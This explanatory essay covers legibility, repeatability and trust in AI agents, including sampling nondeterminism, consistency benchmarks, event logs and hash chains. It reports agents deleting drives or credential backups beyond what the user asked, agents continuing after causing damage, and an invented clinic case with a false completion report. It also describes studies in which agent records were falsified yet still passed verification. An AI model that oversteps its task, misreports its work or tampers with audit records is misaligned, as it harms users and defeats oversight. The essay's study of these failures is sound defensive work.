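# Legibility, determinism and trust in deployed AI agents

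## What legibility, determinism and trust mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, an ordinary program carries it out, and the model receives the result before choosing the next action. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way, and so do programs that sort files, send email or buy things for their users. An agent's mistakes affect real files and accounts, so someone has to decide how much to leave to the agent.

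Arguments about that decision rely heavily on the terms legibility, determinism and trust. Legibility is, roughly, whether a person can tell what the agent is doing. Determinism can mean that a model behaves the same way every time, or that a fixed rule limits what the model can do. Legibility and determinism are supposed to justify trust in the agent. But being able to inspect and restrict an agent may only make people more willing to hand work over, without giving them better grounds for doing so. Distinguishing justified trust from mere willingness to delegate requires fairly exact definitions and a picture of how an agent works.

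### The agent loop

Suppose a laptop owner types, "My disk is nearly full, free up some space." *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent handles a request, and the same steps apply to this task. The harness, which is the ordinary program around the model, assembles a prompt from the request, standing instructions, a list of available tools, and facts about the machine such as the current folder. From this prompt, the model generates text that is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one operation. Here the first tool call would probably be to list the largest folders.

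Nothing has happened to the laptop yet. The harness now runs the command and appends its output to the prompt, such as 60 GB of photos, 41 GB in Downloads and 12 GB of caches (temporary files that programs can rebuild). It then queries the model again with the longer prompt. If the model proposes deleting the caches, the harness deletes them, appends the result and queries the model again. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user.

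The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, such as "I freed 38 GB by clearing caches and old installers." Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for developers who build on Claude Code, gives the same stopping condition. The condition depends only on the form of the model's output. The basic loop does not measure the disk or compare the closing message with the commands that ran, unless the model calls a tool to do so or a developer adds a check. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is usually whatever it changed on the machine, rather than the message.

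Many safeguards operate after the model proposes a tool call and before the harness executes it. The harness can refuse the call, or pause and ask a person. Anthropic's guide describes lists of blocked tools and "hooks", which are pieces of the developer's own code that run before a tool call and can reject it. The model then receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The harness can also log every tool call that passes through it.

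The laptop task has a real counterpart. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that a user asked the agent in Google's coding tool to clear a project's cache and lost an entire drive. The agent then apologised and suggested recovery software. TechRadar calls the user a developer, but the OECD incident entry *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), whose summary is labelled "AI generated", describes a photographer who was not a developer. The discrepancy matters a little because a developer would have had a better chance of understanding the command.

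### Legibility, transparency and explanation

Legibility is how easily a given person can work out, correctly, what an agent did, is doing or is about to do. It depends on the person, so a command that empties a cache folder is legible to a systems administrator but not to most laptop owners. The 2026 study *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined user reports of agents damaging files and concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a tool call does to a filesystem. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Among the reports that recorded the user's awareness, the user noticed the harm immediately in 83%, later in 10% and never in 8%. The last two shares are probably too low, because damage that nobody notices rarely gets reported.

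Transparency is the amount of information available about the agent, whether or not anyone can use it. If the harness saves all 300 commands of a cleanup with their full output, the agent is highly transparent, but the owner may open the file and still not understand what the agent did. She would learn much more from a single accurate line, such as "moved 212 installers to the Trash, changed nothing else", even though it contains far less information.

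Explainability concerns reasons: whether anyone can get an account of why the system did what it did. Having an account is weaker than having a true one. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, worries about text with the shape of an explanation whose function is to secure approval. "I removed that folder because it held only temporary files" could be a faithful report or a gloss, and the sentence itself does not settle which. Lumbroso therefore grades reasons by how much checking they allow:

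- A *legible* reason is one that another person can read. The sentence about temporary files qualifies.
- A *contestable* reason also comes with whatever would overturn it, for example "had the folder held any document you had edited, I would have kept it."
- A *verifiable* reason is one that somebody can check against what the agent actually does, for instance by putting an edited document in such a folder and running the agent again.

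Lumbroso uses "legible" more narrowly than the general definition, applying it to decisions recorded in the decider's own terms so that a peer can assess them. He contrasts this with political scientist James Scott's 1998 sense of legibility, a simplified view from above that lets a state count things but loses local knowledge. A dashboard reading "4,112 files removed, 38 GB freed" is legible in Scott's sense, but it doesn't show whether one of those files was the only copy of somebody's thesis.

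### Legibility and predictability

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) formally separates being easy to read from doing what people expect, which sound like the same thing in everyday speech. It treats them as inferences in opposite directions. An action is legible if an observer can infer the robot's actual goal from it, so that $P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions so far})$ is high for that goal. It is predictable if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, so that $P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})$ is high.

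Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

$$P(G \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P(a \mid G')\,P(G')}$$

The denominator makes legibility depend on how much better $G$ accounts for the action than the rival goals $G'$ do, whereas predictability involves only the actual goal $G$. If a robot arm is reaching for the left of two cups that stand side by side, observers expect it to take a straight path, but most of that path fits either cup. Swinging wide to the left is less predictable but reveals the arm's goal earlier. To calculate these probabilities, Dragan and colleagues assumed that observers expect efficient behaviour, so a motion is likely for a given goal if it reaches that goal efficiently. Their experiments supported the prediction that legibility and predictability can conflict.

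The same thing happens on the laptop. Suppose the owner thinks the agent is equally likely to be following either of two policies: a cautious one that removes only what the machine can rebuild or download again, or one that removes whatever is largest. The agent first lists folders by size. If that action has a 90% chance under either policy (all the numbers here are made up), it is predictable, but the owner's estimate stays at 50–50 and she learns nothing about which policy the agent is following. Next the agent creates a folder called "Installers, can be downloaded again" and moves files into it. If this step has a 2% chance under the cautious policy and a 0.1% chance under the other, it is surprising but also very legible, because the owner should now be about 95% confident in the cautious policy (0.02 / (0.02 + 0.001) ≈ 0.95).

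Users need an agent to be predictable if they plan to leave it running unattended, and legible early on if they plan to watch and step in.

The formal account only partly applies to software agents. A robot choosing between two cups has a short list of possible goals, and the observer knows the list. In one test scenario from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, was casually asked to clean up a folder of five files, including the only backup of some production credentials. It deleted all five, and the automatic check still counted the task as a success. The goal was clear, but the agent interpreted "clean up" too broadly. The benchmark calls an action overeager if the request did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location. An observer who saw the agent delete a scratch file first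 would have had no warning, because a careful agent would have deleted that file too.

The definition of legibility includes the word "correctly" because a planner that can model what an observer will infer can be used to create false inferences as well as true ones. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended the mathematics of legibility to deception. It also found that legible and predictable motion improved performance on a shared physical task and raised people's ratings of trust and comfort. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that exaggerating a motion helped observers up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the motion confused them and they became less confident about the robot's intent.

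### Two meanings of determinism

A model is deterministic in the first sense if the same input gives the same output on every run. This is more clearly called repeatability, and agents generally lack it. As Bolin describes, the harness samples each response from the model, and sampling is only one of several sources of variation between runs. Given the same request on the same laptop, an agent might empty caches on Monday and delete installers on Tuesday.

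In the second sense, determinism is a property of a control around the model. A deterministic control is a rule or barrier that ordinary code enforces, and it treats the same action the same way whatever the model outputs. For example, "Refuse any deletion outside Downloads and the cache folders" is a deterministic control if the harness enforces it, but if it appears only in the prompt, it is an instruction that the model may not follow.

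Neither property guarantees the other. A perfectly repeatable model could delete the photo library on every run, although testing would easily catch this, which is a large part of why repeatability is useful. An enforced rule could keep an erratic model away from the photos even if the model took a different route on every run. So a vendor's claim that an agent is "deterministic" means little until the vendor says which part of the agent is deterministic.

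A rule that always gives the same verdict can also be too coarse. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their tasks, included Progent, a system that enforces hard limits on an agent's actions. For one type of task, the rule allowed the agent to delete only the designated file and did not allow it to create or modify any. Such rules limit which files an agent creates, changes or deletes, but they cannot prevent every unintended edit inside a file the agent may change. On the laptop, a rule that allows deletions in Downloads also allows the agent to delete a tax return that somebody saved only there.

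### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The standard vocabulary for trust in machines comes from research on autopilots, ships and factory controllers. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as letting the agent work unattended on the laptop or acting on its report. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs.

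Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system but still work by hand, because they lack the time to engage it or because the effort of doing so outweighs the benefit. Operators who trust themselves more than the machine also tend to prefer manual control. How often people use an agent is therefore a poor measure of how much they trust it.

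Trust is calibrated when it matches how dependable the agent is on the task at hand. Over-reliance means leaving an agent with work it is not dependable enough to do. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Under-reliance means rejecting good help, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers. Lee and See add that trust should be specific. If an owner sees the agent clear caches well, roughly the right conclusion is that she can trust it with caches but not yet with her Documents folder, rather than that it is reliable in general.

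The evidence a person needs also depends on how she relies on the agent. In *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) consider the same code patch in two settings. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the main questions are whether it is correct and whether it fits the surrounding code. If the agent commits the patch without review, the severity of a failure matters most, along with whether the agent behaves consistently, because it will also make the next such decision unsupervised. In their framework, they distinguish verifiability (whether anyone can check the output) from stability (whether the agent acts similarly in similar cases). The distinction is useful because legibility bears mostly on verifiability and repeatability on stability. The framework is conceptual, and V and colleagues leave its validation to later empirical work.

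Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. For the laptop owner, performance would be the agent's record of cleaning twenty disks without losing anything. Process would be an understanding of how the agent works, for example that it can delete only from certain folders and that everything in them is replaceable. Purpose would be the belief that its makers built it for jobs like this one. People do not necessarily start from the best evidence. In one experiment that Lee and See review, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with high trust on that basis. Trust that rests on only one of these grounds tends to be fragile.

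According to the studies in the same review, a small fault with unpredictable results could damage trust more than a large but constant one, since people can learn to work around a constant error. If that holds for AI agents, poor repeatability would reduce people's trust in them even where their average performance is good.

Inspection can help most with trust based on process, but only for part of the system. The harness's rules are ordinary code that a competent person can read and test, so an owner can have solid grounds for believing "it cannot touch my photos". The model can't be checked in the same way, and a log shows its actions but not the procedure that produced them. An owner who reads ten logs and decides that the agent "always checks whether a file is replaceable" has generalised from past behaviour. That is evidence about performance, even if it feels like insight into the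 mechanism, but it can still be good evidence. Lee and See recommend showing operators a system's past performance and how it varied with the situation, and an agent's records could supply both if they include outcomes. Inspection helps least with trust based on purpose, because a careless agent that has not yet come across an irreplaceable file can leave the same log of harmless deletions as a careful one.

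Lee and See warn that making information available does not by itself produce appropriate trust, and they advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They also distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs well, from "trustable" automation, whose users can judge when to rely on it. High performance sometimes requires algorithms that are very hard to understand, so a simpler and less capable system may occasionally be the better choice. A utility that only empties caches will free less space than an agent that assesses every file, but its owner knows what she is relying on. Lee and See considered it an open research question how far better interfaces and training could reduce that trade-off.

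## Why the same agent acts differently on different runs

Several mechanisms can make an agent act differently when given the same request twice. Users can switch off only one of them, random sampling, and only on some models.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. A setting called the temperature, $T$, determines how strongly the draw favours high scores:

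$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the next token must be either "caches", with a score of 2, or "installers", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "caches" has a 73% chance of being chosen. At 0.5 the chance is 88%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. A temperature of exactly zero would make the formula divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead.

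A changed word matters more in an agent than in a chatbot. If the word is part of a command, the harness runs a different command and appends a different result to the prompt, so every later step starts from different text.

A model's output still varies between runs at a temperature of zero, the setting that ought to make it repeatable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, do not let users set the temperature to zero.

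### Rounding and server load

Computers store the numbers inside a model in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. The result of each addition may be rounded, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 = 1004 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008 rounds to 1010. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which eight numbers whose true sum is zero produced 102 different totals when he shuffled their order.

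Horace He argues that language models' output does not vary for the reason often given, which is that a graphics processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and so perform additions in an unpredictable order. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same processor, gives exactly the same result.

An agent's output can vary with the load on the server. A server handles many people's requests together in a batch, and it splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes because that is faster. A different split changes the order of additions, which slightly changes the token scores through rounding. The server would produce the same output given the same set of requests, but each user controls only her own request, so the effect of everyone else's traffic seems random to her. These differences usually don't change the text, but when two tokens have almost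 equal scores, a rounding difference can swap them, and the text diverges from there.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 distinct answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

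The fix was to rewrite the calculations so that each request's additions always happen in the same order, whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations are slower, though. On a smaller model, a test load that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with a better one.

*LLM-42* (2026) tested a server with eleven simultaneous requests and found that total throughput fell by 56% when just one of them needed repeatable output, because the whole batch had to use slower, batch-invariant calculations. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the batch shapes that the server uses, and reports 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant serving.

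Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes that two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer. They varied the batch size, how the server split long prompts, and what it reused from memory. vLLM's mode passed every comparison on one Llama model. On a Gemma model, both programs' modes produced mismatched scores in every category of test. A mismatch in the scores does not necessarily change the chosen token, and Qin and colleagues do not consider it necessarily a bug. Their own system passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models but was slower than the ordinary, non-repeatable modes. People who run their own model server can therefore get repeatable output if they accept some loss of speed, while customers of a hosted model depend on the provider to offer it.

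### Changed surroundings and changed models

Even a perfectly repeatable model gives the same output only for the same input, and an agent's input includes whatever it reads. The date in the prompt, the files in a folder and the results of a web search can all change between runs. Some changes affect only the format. Rabanser and colleagues renamed data fields, rewrote "14:00:00" as "2:00 PM" and wrapped tool results in an extra layer of structure. Most models handled these changes well, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept only 92% of its normal accuracy on one set of tasks, according to the team's online dashboard page *taubench airline*. The changes were mild and did not include new versions of a tool or a reorganised database.

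A provider can also replace the model without changing the product name, or a vendor can edit the standing instructions, so that the owner's request goes to a different system. The guarantee in *Vosti* holds only for fixed model weights, number formats and hardware platform. An unannounced update also weakens the evidence from past runs, since twenty clean disks show only how the old model behaved. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan advise developers to retest agents as models and environments change, but a user who doesn't know about an update has no reason to retest.

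### Measuring consistency with pass^k

An average success rate does not show whether an agent fails at the same tasks each time. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers, introduced a measure that does. It is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If $\theta$ is the chance of success on a given task and the attempts are independent, then

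$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\theta^k\right]$$

Two agents can have the same 90% average success rate but different values of pass^8, the average probability of succeeding at a task eight times in a row. If the first agent has a 90% chance on every task, its pass^8 is $0.9^8$, or 43%. If the second always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is much easier to manage, because after a few trials its owner knows which tasks to do herself. The first agent's 43% is the lowest possible pass^8 for a 90% average, because $\theta^8$ curves upward as a function of a task's success rate $\theta$, so any difference between tasks raises its mean.

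Testers have to estimate $\theta$ from a limited number of runs. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeed, *τ-bench* estimates the chance that $k$ runs all succeed as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs and $k = 2$, six of the ten pairs qualify, which gives 0.6. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, but this method overestimates the chance on average.

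*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early result in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks but succeeded in all eight attempts at the same task only 25% of the time. An agent with a 61% chance of success on every task would have succeeded in all eight only about 2% of the time, so many of GPT-4o's failures must have been on the same tasks.

### How consistent agents were in 2026

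Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where possible. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark that requires web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They scored each task's outcome consistency as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three succeed.

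Consistency was modest even for the newest models tested. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. A fixed workflow, where ordinary code sets the order of steps, would remove this variation. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the study suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. Consistency also depended on the type of task. The dashboard's summary page for GPT-5.5, *Agent*, gives an overall consistency score (covering outcomes, paths and costs) of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on the other benchmark.

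From these results, Rabanser and colleagues concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. They take seriously the objection that a sufficiently accurate agent would be reliable anyway, but answer that high-stakes unsupervised work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before consistency stopped mattering. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level.

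More recent models complicate the picture. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, and ran every task 20 times. A run passed only if the company's records ended up in the right state with no extra changes. Sorting the tasks into always, sometimes and never solved, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does, separates models that the average puts close together:

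| Model | Average success | Passed all 20 runs | Mixed results | Failed all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but Astra succeeded on every run for more than three times as many tasks. A manager who wants to know which jobs to hand over entirely should prefer Astra. Kimi-K3 could be the better choice when an automatic check can pick a good result from several attempts, because it passed 476 tasks at least once, compared with 360 for Astra. This works only if failed attempts do no lasting harm, which rules out jobs like deleting files.

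Astra also had far fewer mixed results than the two earlier OpenAI models in the table, so the finding that consistency barely improves may already be out of date for some developers' models. But this evidence comes from one benchmark, and its simulated customers may cause some of the variation by wording their replies differently from run to run. Consistency also depends on the kind of decision a task requires. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on tasks labelled "go" than on those labelled "stop", while Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on "stop" tasks.

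### What repeatability buys

Repeatability helps most when something has gone wrong. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder in 0.8% of runs, the same rate at which "New York City" appeared in the Feynman experiment. A developer who reruns the task 100 times has a 55% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If the agent is repeatable, and the harness can feed it the recorded tool results from the original run, she sees the fault on the first try. Similarly, Qin and colleagues note that without repeatability, a server operator cannot reproduce a request without also recreating the load and memory state under which it first ran. Repeatability doesn't require a temperature of zero, because software can save the starting state of its random number generator and repeat the same draws.

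A repeatable agent needs fewer runs in regression tests, which developers rerun after each change to check whether they have broken anything. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, one failed run after a change is very weak evidence that the change caused the failure. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% with reasonable confidence takes about 200 runs of each version. With a repeatable agent, one run of each version shows whether the change broke that exact test.

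### Repeatable and wrong

None of this makes the agent's actions right, and *Vosti* explicitly excludes correctness from its definition of determinism. GPT-6 Astra failed 147 of the business tasks on all 20 runs. Kimi-K3 failed only 31 on every run, so it could do at least 116 of the tasks that Astra always failed. Such constant failures are easy to find if someone checks the results. If nobody does, and people forgive constant errors as readily as the operators in Lee and See's review did, making an agent repeatable could increase trust in it without making it right more often.

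Repeatability also applies only to identical inputs. "Free up some space" and "clear out what I don't need" are different inputs, and a perfectly repeatable agent could always empty caches for the first and always delete old documents for the second. Rabanser and colleagues tested this sensitivity by rewording each task five ways without changing its meaning. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, and GPT-5.5 lost none, but several models did markedly worse on the open-ended GAIA questions. The researchers' explanation is that a customer-service agent has few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, while an agent searching the web may choose a different strategy and compound the error at each step.

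Variation between runs can be a useful warning. If an agent chooses a different folder to delete in each of three trial runs on a copy of the disk, the owner learns that her request was ambiguous or the agent was unsure. A repeatable agent would choose the same folder each time, so she would not get this warning. She could still detect some of these problems by rewording the request between trials and comparing what the agent does.

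## Records a person can inspect: logs, plans, memory files and version histories

A person can find out what an agent did on a particular run without making it repeat the run, if the record is good enough. Agents leave several kinds of record. Some only describe the past, while others are inspectable state, which a person can read and the agent's next action depends on.

| Record | Who writes it | What a reader can check | What it omits |
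|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | The harness | Which tool calls ran, in what order, with what arguments and results | Anything the harness did not write down; why the model chose each call |
| Plan or to-do list | The agent | What the agent intends to do next | Whether a ticked step really happened; steps the agent never listed |
| Memory file | The user, the agent or both | Facts and instructions carried over from earlier sessions | Whether the model received a given line, or followed it |
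| File differences and version history | A version-control program such as Git, though the agent may write the descriptions | Exactly which lines changed between two saved versions | Changes between saves; effects outside the tracked folder, such as sent email |
| Checkpoint | The harness | What the tracked files contained at an earlier moment | Changes made by routes the harness does not track |

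A plan is useful mainly because a person can read it before the agent acts. If the agent on the laptop writes "1. List large folders. 2. Empty caches. 3. Delete documents older than two years", the owner can object to the third step before it runs. The plan usually stays in the prompt, so it also influences what the model does next. But nothing in the basic loop forces the agent to follow its plan. A tick beside a step shows only that the agent has marked it as done, so checking whether it was done requires a record that the agent did not write.

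### How an event log works

A harness builds an event log by adding an entry for each thing that happens and never changing the earlier ones. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes an open-source system, ActiveGraph, in which each event has an identifier, a type, its contents, the person or component that produced it, a pointer to the event that triggered it, and a time. The system does not store its current state separately. It calculates the state from the log, one event at a time:

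$$S(t) = F(S(t-1),\ e(t))$$

Here $S(t)$ is the state after event $t$, $e(t)$ is the event, and $F$ is a rule in ordinary code. Anyone who has the log can start from the empty state, apply the first 40 events and recover the state after event 40, just as a bank balance can be calculated from a list of payments.

This works only if the code gives the same answer every time. ActiveGraph's rules therefore forbid the code that reacts to events from reading the clock or drawing random numbers directly. The code must use the time recorded in the event instead.

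*L3M* (2026) applies the same idea to the prompt. Its harness builds the model's entire input from the log, so a reader can reconstruct that input at any step. Keeping such a log takes little time. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), on a toolkit for building coding agents, reports that saving an event took under a millisecond and recovering after a crash took under 20 milliseconds. *ESAA* (2026) tested the method on two software projects, the larger of which had four agents working at once and produced 86 events. In both, replaying the log gave the same final state as the original run, which confirms that the log recorded the changes correctly but doesn't show whether the software was good.

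### Tracing a wrong appointment

Suppose a clinic's receptionist tells an agent, "Dr Osei is away on Tuesday 10 November. Move her two patients to the same times on Thursday 12 November." The log of this invented case has five events:

| $t$ | Event $e(t)$ | Bookings in state $S(t)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The receptionist makes the request | None read yet |
| 2 | The agent lists the day's bookings, and the calendar returns two | Khan 10 Nov, 09:00; Lewis 10 Nov, 11:30 |
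| 3 | The agent moves Khan to "2026-11-12", and the calendar returns "moved to 12 November" | Khan 12 Nov, 09:00; Lewis 10 Nov, 11:30 |
| 4 | The agent moves Lewis to "12/11/2026", and the calendar returns "moved to 11 December" | Khan 12 Nov, 09:00; Lewis 11 Dec, 11:30 |
| 5 | The agent reports that both patients are booked for 12 November | Unchanged |

Lewis arrives on 12 November and is not on the list. The clinic's technician rebuilds the states from the log and finds that $S(3)$ is correct and $S(4)$ is wrong, so event 4 introduced the error. With a longer log, she could check the middle state first and then keep halving the range that could contain the error. If the error persists once it appears, about ten checks are enough for a thousand events.

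Event 4 also shows the cause. The model wrote the date with the day first, and the calendar program read it with the month first. Making the calendar reject ambiguous dates would fix this, and is more useful than telling the agent to be careful. If the log had recorded only "move appointment: succeeded", the technician could not have told whether the model chose the wrong date or the calendar misread the right one. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a current draft internet standard for agents has this gap, because its minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient of an email.

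The agent's closing message was false, and the evidence against it was one line earlier in the log, but nobody had compared the two. The log does not show why the model changed its date format between events 3 and 4.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well readers identify faults from such records. They ran five coding agents on 14 tasks and asked three language models to name the fault each run had addressed. Given the record, the failing test's output and the final code changes, the models were right in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs. Given only the final code, none exceeded 17%. Some of that gain may come from the test output rather than the record. Five people also read one record per task, and a majority named the fault in 11 of the 14 tasks.

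### Replaying a run that the model would not repeat

The log contains the model's responses, so rebuilding a state does not require the model to behave the same way twice. ActiveGraph stores each response under a fingerprint of the complete request. When a replay reaches the same request, the system returns the stored response instead of calling the model. It also reuses stored tool results, so replaying the clinic's log would not move Khan's appointment a second time.

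Nakajima says explicitly that this makes the replay repeatable, but not the agent. One sample event is labeled "deterministic" because its temperature is zero, but only the stored response guarantees the same output.

In strict mode, replay runs the system's code again and compares each new event with the recorded one. It stops at the first difference, which exposes code that breaks the rule about clocks and random numbers. In permissive mode, replay sends edited requests to the live model and takes everything else from storage.

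A developer can also branch a run, which Nakajima calls forking. If she changes one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, she has to rerun only the steps from 150 onward, because the earlier ones come from storage. In *L3M*, rewinding and forking use the same calculation as replay, applied to a shorter stretch of the log.

The clinic's technician could fork the run after event 3 and try the stricter calendar program. But the model would generate new output from that point, and it might write the second date clearly this time, in which case the new program would not receive the ambiguous date. A better test is to feed the recorded call from event 4 directly to the new program, which should reject it every time. Neither test undoes anything that happened outside the log, such as a text message that told Lewis to come in December.

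### What a hash chain proves

Suppose someone at the clinic edits event 4 afterwards so that the date looks right. A hash chain is meant to expose this. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a one-character change to the text gives a different fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

$$h(t) = H(h(t-1),\ e(t))$$

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple hash chain that starts from the fixed word "GENESIS". A checking program recalculates every fingerprint and reports the first mismatch. If somebody edits event 4 without changing any fingerprints, the check fails at event 4. If they also recalculate that event's fingerprint, $h(4)$, the check fails at event 5.

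Someone who can rewrite the whole file can change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, and the forged chain will pass verification. Cutting off the last few entries also leaves a valid, shorter chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization system for agents. Because of these weaknesses, the system lets operators copy the latest fingerprint to outside storage that prevents overwriting. A chain that matches the stored copy proves only that the entries up to that fingerprint have not changed since someone stored it.

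A clinic can still delete patients' details if the chain is designed to allow it. In *aiAuthZ*, the fingerprints cover digests of the contents rather than the encrypted contents, so an operator can erase the contents after a set period and the chain still verifies.

A valid hash chain doesn't prove that the record was complete or true when the harness wrote it. If the harness had never recorded event 4, the remaining four entries would still form a valid chain. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to the coding agent aider and making its harness falsify the record during the run. The chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the harness left out a reply from the model and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

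### Who wrote the record

*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) calls for automatic journals of agents' activity and treats such transparency as a foundation for users' trust. That trust is well founded only if the journals are accurate. Dai and colleagues had a language model examine 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. A second model, from another company, also found none.

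Records can mislead readers by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Such rejections left gaps in the records of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Overall, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader. Nearly all of them came from SWE-agent, so the problem seems mostly specific to that harness. A reader still could not tell from a record whether it was misleading.

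Careful readers can still miss alterations to a record. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 records and gave every altered copy to three people. By majority vote, the readers judged 37% of the altered records to be altered, along with 10% of the untouched ones. The best model caught about half of the altered records and rarely flagged an untouched one. The models also overestimated the share of their citations that had support beyond the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. A reader can therefore get the right answer about a fault from a record and still be too confident in how well she has checked it.

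Dai and colleagues succeeded by keeping a second record outside the harness. It contained every message between the harness and the model, as well as the processes that started and the files that changed. A program then checked this record and the harness's own record against each other. In the strictest test, where the team fixed the comparison rules before any run, the program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes each, and every record format needed its own short set of rules.

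The calendar's own change history is a natural second record for the clinic. Zhao gives a similar example: an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail server shows four. The agent could have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person could have sent it from the same account, so even two records may not be enough to tell whether the agent's log is complete.

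Zhao also proves, under explicit assumptions, that supporting a claim about an agent takes more than refuting it. For example, one genuine log entry showing that the agent moved another doctor's patient refutes the claim "the agent moved only Dr Osei's patients." A harness's own log cannot establish that claim, however many harmless entries it contains, because the log would look the same if the harness had left out a harmful one. Establishing the claim requires a record that would include any such move, such as the history of a calendar that every change must go through.

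### Version histories and checkpoints

File differences partly avoid the problem of who wrote the log, because a program calculates them from the files themselves. If an agent reports that it "only fixed a typo" and the comparison shows 40 changed lines, the report is wrong whatever the log contains. A version-control program such as Git saves successive versions and can compare any two. It covers only the folders that somebody has put under its control, which for most people do not include their photos. A comparison also does not show where the new text came from.

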